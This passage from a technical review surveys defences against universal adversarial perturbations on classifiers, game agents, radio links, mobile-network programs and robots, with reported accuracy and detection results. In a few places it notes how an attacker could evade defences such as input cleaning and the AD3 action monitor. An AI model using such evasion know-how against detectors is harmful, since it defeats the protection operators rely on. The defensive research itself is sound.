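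Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that GTRS-DP makes a good surrogate because it refines its paths in 100 denoising steps, which spreads the disruption over many levels of detail. Perturbations made on Diffusion Policy, which also refines its actions in many steps, transferred well too. But to save memory, the driving study's attack ran GTRS-DP with only five steps when computing the perturbations, so the full 100-step process is unlikely to be the cause.

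## Defences and what they achieved

### Retraining on stored perturbations

One defence is to include perturbed inputs in the training data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in 2016 on the image classifier VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations for it, then trained it for five more passes over the data, adding one of the ten to each image with a probability of one half.

Retraining lowered the fooling rate from 93.7% to 76.2%, measured with a new universal perturbation computed against the retrained network. Repeating the whole procedure on the retrained network raised the rate to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

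Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because these ten perturbations stayed the same while the network changed, so the network could learn to cope with them and remain vulnerable to others. Ordinary adversarial training instead computes new perturbations against the network's current weights at every step.

### Universal adversarial training

In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues instead let the perturbation change along with the network. Write w for the network's weights and l for its loss on one image. They look for the weights that make the loss small even under the worst universal perturbation:

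min over w, max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε, of (1/N) Σ l(w, xᵢ + v)

Solving the inner problem exactly would mean computing a new universal perturbation after every change to the weights. The researchers avoid this by alternating two short steps on each batch of images:

1. Add the current v to the images and adjust w to lower the loss.
2. Move v by ε along the sign of the batch's average gradient, then clip it to the budget.

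Each batch starts with the perturbation v from the previous batch, so v keeps improving throughout training. The second step needs its own gradient calculation, which doubles the training computation. A faster version gets the gradients for w and v from the same calculation and adds almost no computation.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack changes no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. The researchers computed a new attack against each trained network.

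| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Input-specific, FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Input-specific, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Training against input-specific PGD also protects against universal perturbations, since a network that resists every small change to an image resists the fixed ones too. But it takes about four times as much computation as universal training and reduces accuracy on clean images more. Universal training does not provide the same wider protection, and the universally trained network's accuracy fell to 17.2% when the attacker computed a PGD perturbation for each image.

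Defending classifiers was harder on ImageNet. With a budget of 10, universal training raised the accuracy of the classifier AlexNet under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, compute one perturbation for each small group of images. Their method falls between ordinary adversarial training, which computes one for each image, and universal adversarial training, which computes one for all images. They report high robustness to universal perturbations with a smaller loss of accuracy than ordinary adversarial training causes. More recently, Sun and colleagues found that a few neurons dominate a network's response to a universal perturbation. Their defence, Democratic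 Training, adjusts an existing classifier to reduce that dominance.

### Certified bounds

These tests show only that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. The usual method calculates the range of values that each number in the network could take. Suppose the score for the correct label exceeds the score for the other label by 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The difference then lies between 2(0.4) − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2(0.6) − 0.2 = 1.0, so it is always positive and the attacker cannot change the label. Over many layers, the calculated ranges grow much wider than the real ones, so a network usually needs special training before the method can prove anything useful.

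Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, adapted certified training to universal attacks with a method called CITRUS. They compute an adversarial perturbation for each image in a batch, then train the network to classify each image correctly when it carries the perturbations computed for the other images, or anything in a small range around them. They don't train the network to resist an image's own perturbation, because a perturbation that fools the network on only one image isn't universal.

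Xu and Singh's method leaves out an image's own perturbation. When they put it back, accuracy on clean images fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while certified accuracy hardly changed.

They measured certified accuracy by taking test images in sets of five and calculating how many the network is guaranteed to classify correctly under any single perturbation added to all five. Because each set can have a different worst perturbation, the average over the sets is a lower limit on accuracy when the same perturbation is added to every test image. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. SABR and TAPS are earlier certified methods designed for input-specific attacks.

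| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial training | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| SABR | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| TAPS | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |

At this budget, CITRUS improves accuracy on clean images by about ten percentage points but proves slightly less than the two older methods.

The 0.9% is a proven lower limit on the universally trained network's robustness, and does not mean that an attacker could fool the network on the other 99% of images. Attacks give an upper limit, which is far higher for this kind of training. Networks trained this way kept over 91% accuracy under the attacks of 2018.

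Xu and Singh tested only image classifiers, and they warn that even for these, a certificate against universal perturbations could create false confidence where input-specific attacks are possible. Such a certificate would also be of limited use for a controller, because it covers single decisions and not the return over an episode.

### Training game agents to keep their decisions

For game agents, Tekgul and colleagues tested a training method called SA-MDP (state-adversarial Markov decision process), which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. It adds a penalty, called a regulariser, to the normal training loss. For a DQN agent whose best action in situation s is a*, the penalty is

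max( −c, max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε and a ≠ a* of [Q(s + r, a) − Q(s + r, a*)] )

Here r is any change within the budget ε, and c is the lead that a* should have over the other actions. Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 2.0 and "down" has 1.8, but the worst permitted change to the picture turns these into 1.8 and 1.9. The Q-value of "down" minus that of "up" is then +0.1, and training pushes this difference down until "up" leads by at least c under every permitted change. The penalty covers every change within ε, including universal perturbations, so training doesn't have to compute one.

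Tekgul and colleagues tested downloaded agents that had been trained this way with an ε of 1/255, or about 0.004. On Pong, these agents kept the full score of 21 under all five attacks at ε = 0.01, more than twice the training budget. At 0.02, the universal attacks reduced the score to between −20.6 and −21.

On Freeway, the decline was more gradual. The agent scored 30 without an attack, compared with 34 for an ordinary agent. It still scored at least 29 at ε = 0.02 and about 21 at 0.05. A larger training budget might seem the natural remedy, but the researchers report that it produced agents that played poorly. (The comparison with ordinary agents isn't exact, because the SA-MDP agents receive one frame at a time instead of four.)

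### Adversarial training and distillation in a mobile network

Gajjar and colleagues tested two training defences on the jamming detector and the power-saving program. For adversarial training, they perturbed 1,500 normal inputs to the jamming detector at each of seven budgets from 0.02 to 0.5, then trained on the resulting 10,500 inputs alongside the originals.

The other defence, distillation, trains one network on the output probabilities of another. Dividing the first network's scores by a temperature, T, softens these probabilities. With scores of 4 and 0 for two labels, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 60% and 40% at T = 10. The second network learns smoother decisions from the softened probabilities, which is supposed to leave an attacker with weaker gradients to follow.

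Both defences made the attack on the jamming detector harder, but neither stopped it. The attacker needed an extra 0.05 of average distortion to overcome distillation and 0.16 to overcome adversarial training. Gajjar and colleagues put the limit of adversarial training at a distortion of about 0.35. The universal patterns in their main tests had an average distortion of at most 0.17, even at the largest budget. If the two figures are on the same scale, adversarial training may have withstood patterns of that size, which would make it more useful than the paper's conclusion suggests.

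However, the test favoured the defender, because Gajjar and colleagues made the training examples with DenseNet, the same surrogate that the attacker used. A real operator wouldn't know which surrogate an attacker had chosen. For the power-saving program, adversarial training was again the better defence overall, although distillation did better at small budgets. MobileNet had produced much stronger universal perturbations than DenseNet against this program, so an attacker who switched to MobileNet might do better than the attacker in the test.

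In contrast, the laboratory's earlier study, by Chiejina and colleagues, found that distillation worked better than adversarial training and raised the picture-based detector's accuracy from 0% to 96% at ε = 0.1. The weak gradients left by distillation could hinder their white-box attacker but not one who computes everything on a surrogate model. Gajjar and colleagues give a similar explanation for why distillation failed in their test.

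### Cleaning the input

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, put a second network in front of the classifier and trained it to remove universal perturbations. They report that this network also works with other classifiers. The defence leaves the classifier unchanged, which may suit operators who do not want to retrain a model that already works.

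An attacker who knows about the cleaning network can defeat this defence by computing a perturbation that gets through both networks. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier researchers had easily defeated similar defences this way, at least with input-specific attacks.

A simpler defence is to add random noise to each input to disturb the pattern, but an attacker can prepare for that too. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes patterns computed to withstand such changes. On CIFAR-10, with random noise of up to 0.1 added to the pattern, the attack's success rate stayed above 90% in more than 97% of random draws, compared with at most 30% of draws for patterns from other methods.

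### Predicting the next frame

Visual Foresight, a 2017 defence for game-playing agents, relies on a game's next frame being fairly predictable. A separate network predicts the current frame from the previous three frames and the actions taken. The defence then compares the agent's Q-values for the predicted frame with those for the frame it received. If they differ by more than a threshold, the defence treats the received frame as perturbed and uses the agent's action for the predicted frame.

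The table shows the average scores on Pong from the tests by Tekgul and colleagues, with SA-MDP for comparison.

| Attack | Visual Foresight, ε = 0.01 | SA-MDP, ε = 0.01 | Visual Foresight, ε = 0.02 | SA-MDP, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| FGSM | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −14.6 |
| UAP-S | 0.7 | 21.0 | 9.4 | −20.6 |
| UAP-O | 0.4 | 21.0 | 5.3 | −20.6 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | 21.0 | −20.5 | −21.0 |

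Visual Foresight fully restored the agent's play under FGSM. Under UAP-S and UAP-O, it recovered only about half of the lost points at the smaller perturbation budget, and it had no effect against OSFW(U). The paper calls it effective against UAP-S, but this overstates a score of 0.7 on a scale from −21 to 21.

A likely reason for the difference is that a universal pattern is also present in the earlier frames. The network that predicts the next frame may reproduce the pattern along with the ball and the bats, so that the predicted and received frames lead to the same wrong action and the defence detects no conflict. FGSM's pattern changes from frame to frame, so it is harder to reproduce in the predicted frame. This would also explain why OSFW, which keeps one pattern for the rest of a game, defeated Visual Foresight. Tekgul and colleagues did not test this explanation.

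### Watching the sequence of actions

Tekgul and colleagues developed AD3 (action distribution divergence detector), which monitors the agent's actions rather than the images it receives. In normal play, some actions tend to follow others. For example, an agent that has just moved its bat up might move it up again 70% of the time, and an attack could lower this to 40%.

The detector learns these frequencies from 12 games without an attack. Its threshold is based on how far play strays from them in another 24 such games. During play, it keeps updating the frequencies for the current game and raises an alarm if they stay too far from normal for long enough. On Pong, it ignores the first 400 steps, when there are too few actions for a stable estimate.

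The researchers tested five attacks on three agents per game at ε = 0.01. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of attacked games that set off an alarm.

- On Pong, both were perfect in every case.
- On Freeway, there were no false alarms, but recall fell as low as 0.5.
- On Breakout, precision was 0.7 and recall perfect for four of the attacks on the DQN agent. For OSFW(U), both were 0.2.

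If the test had equal numbers of attacked and normal games, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall means about four in ten normal games set off an alarm. That would be far too many for a system in daily use. Attacks are difficult to detect in Breakout because a game under attack can end after 112 steps, before the frequencies settle.

The worst misses on Freeway were less serious, because those attacks changed few actions and the agent still scored well. But on Breakout, OSFW(U) ruined the DQN agent's play and went undetected in most episodes. Even these results may be optimistic, since Tekgul and colleagues chose the detector's settings separately for each game and agent to best balance precision and recall.

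AD3's developers did not test it against an attacker who knows about the defence. They acknowledge that such an attacker could perturb fewer frames, though this would also do less damage. An attacker with a separate mask for each action, as in CopyCAT, might do better by choosing harmful actions in a sequence that looks normal.

An alarm also doesn't restore the agent's play. Tekgul and colleagues stopped each Pong game when the alarm went off and counted it as not lost. This reduced the share of lost games from 100% to zero, including at ε = 0.02, where SA-MDP failed. Stopping is reasonable in Pong but may not be for a car on a motorway. An attacker who only wants to interrupt a service could also set off the alarm on purpose.

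### Estimating and subtracting the pattern

A universal perturbation is the same for every input, so a defender can estimate and subtract it. This largely worked in the radio tests by Bahramali and colleagues until the attacker used a generator to vary the perturbation.

The researchers also tested how much a defender would need to know about the generator, using the link with a neural encoder and decoder. A defender with an exact copy of the generator could remove the attack's effect, but the researchers consider it unlikely that a defender would have one, since pilot signals don't reveal the generator's weights. A defender who knew only the generator's structure and trained a new one on the same data made the errors worse.

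Subtracting the wrong pattern adds a second disturbance. If the attacker's pattern and the defender's guess are unrelated and have the same norm, the remaining perturbation has √2 times the norm of the original, and so twice its power.

Cameras have no pilot signals, but a defender could compare the average of many recent pictures with an average from normal operation. Suppose a pixel typically varies by 50 grey levels from one picture to the next. Over 10,000 independent pictures, the uncertainty in its average falls to 50/√10,000 = 0.5 levels, so a fixed change of 10 levels would stand out. However, successive video frames are far from independent, and a change in the light also shifts the average. Varied patterns would defeat this check too, unless they shared a part that remained after averaging. The subtraction tests here all used simulated radio links, so they don't show how well the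 idea would work for game agents or robots.

### Protecting the measurements and limiting the actions

Another option is to stop the attacker from changing the input. The Open RAN specifications already require programs to prove their identity before they can use the network's shared measurements, and access rules determine which data each program may read or change. Gajjar and colleagues point out that a badly configured rule can let a program alter measurements it only needs to read. Most controllers also don't monitor what a program does once the operator has admitted it.

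The researchers recommend regular audits of these permissions, continuous monitoring of the programs and automatic checks for unusual measurements, but they did not test any of these. Removing unnecessary write access should work whatever perturbation the attacker has computed, but they did not measure how many attacks it would prevent. It also does nothing against a patch in front of a robot's camera or a signal sent over the air, because the sensor accurately records what the attacker has put there.

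Cross-checking sensors could help in those cases. For example, a robot might compare its arm's position in the camera picture with its joint readings and stop if they disagree. This works only if the attacker can't alter both sources. In Kalra and colleagues' tests on robot arms, the attack changed the pictures from both cameras, so comparing them might have revealed little, but it did not change the gripper's position reading.

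An operator can also limit how much a controller may do at once. A fixed rule could prevent the power-saving program from switching off both of a sector's capacity cells in a single decision. A perturbation that stayed in place might still make the program switch off the second cell at the next decision, 15 minutes later, so the rule would mainly give someone time to notice. A stricter rule could keep both cells on whenever many phones are connected, provided the count comes from a source the attacker can't change.

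Sensor cross-checks and action limits are engineering suggestions, and this section includes no tests of them against universal perturbations. The measured results in this section come from image classifiers, game agents, radio links and mobile-network programs. They may not hold for robots, where a single wrong movement can end the task.
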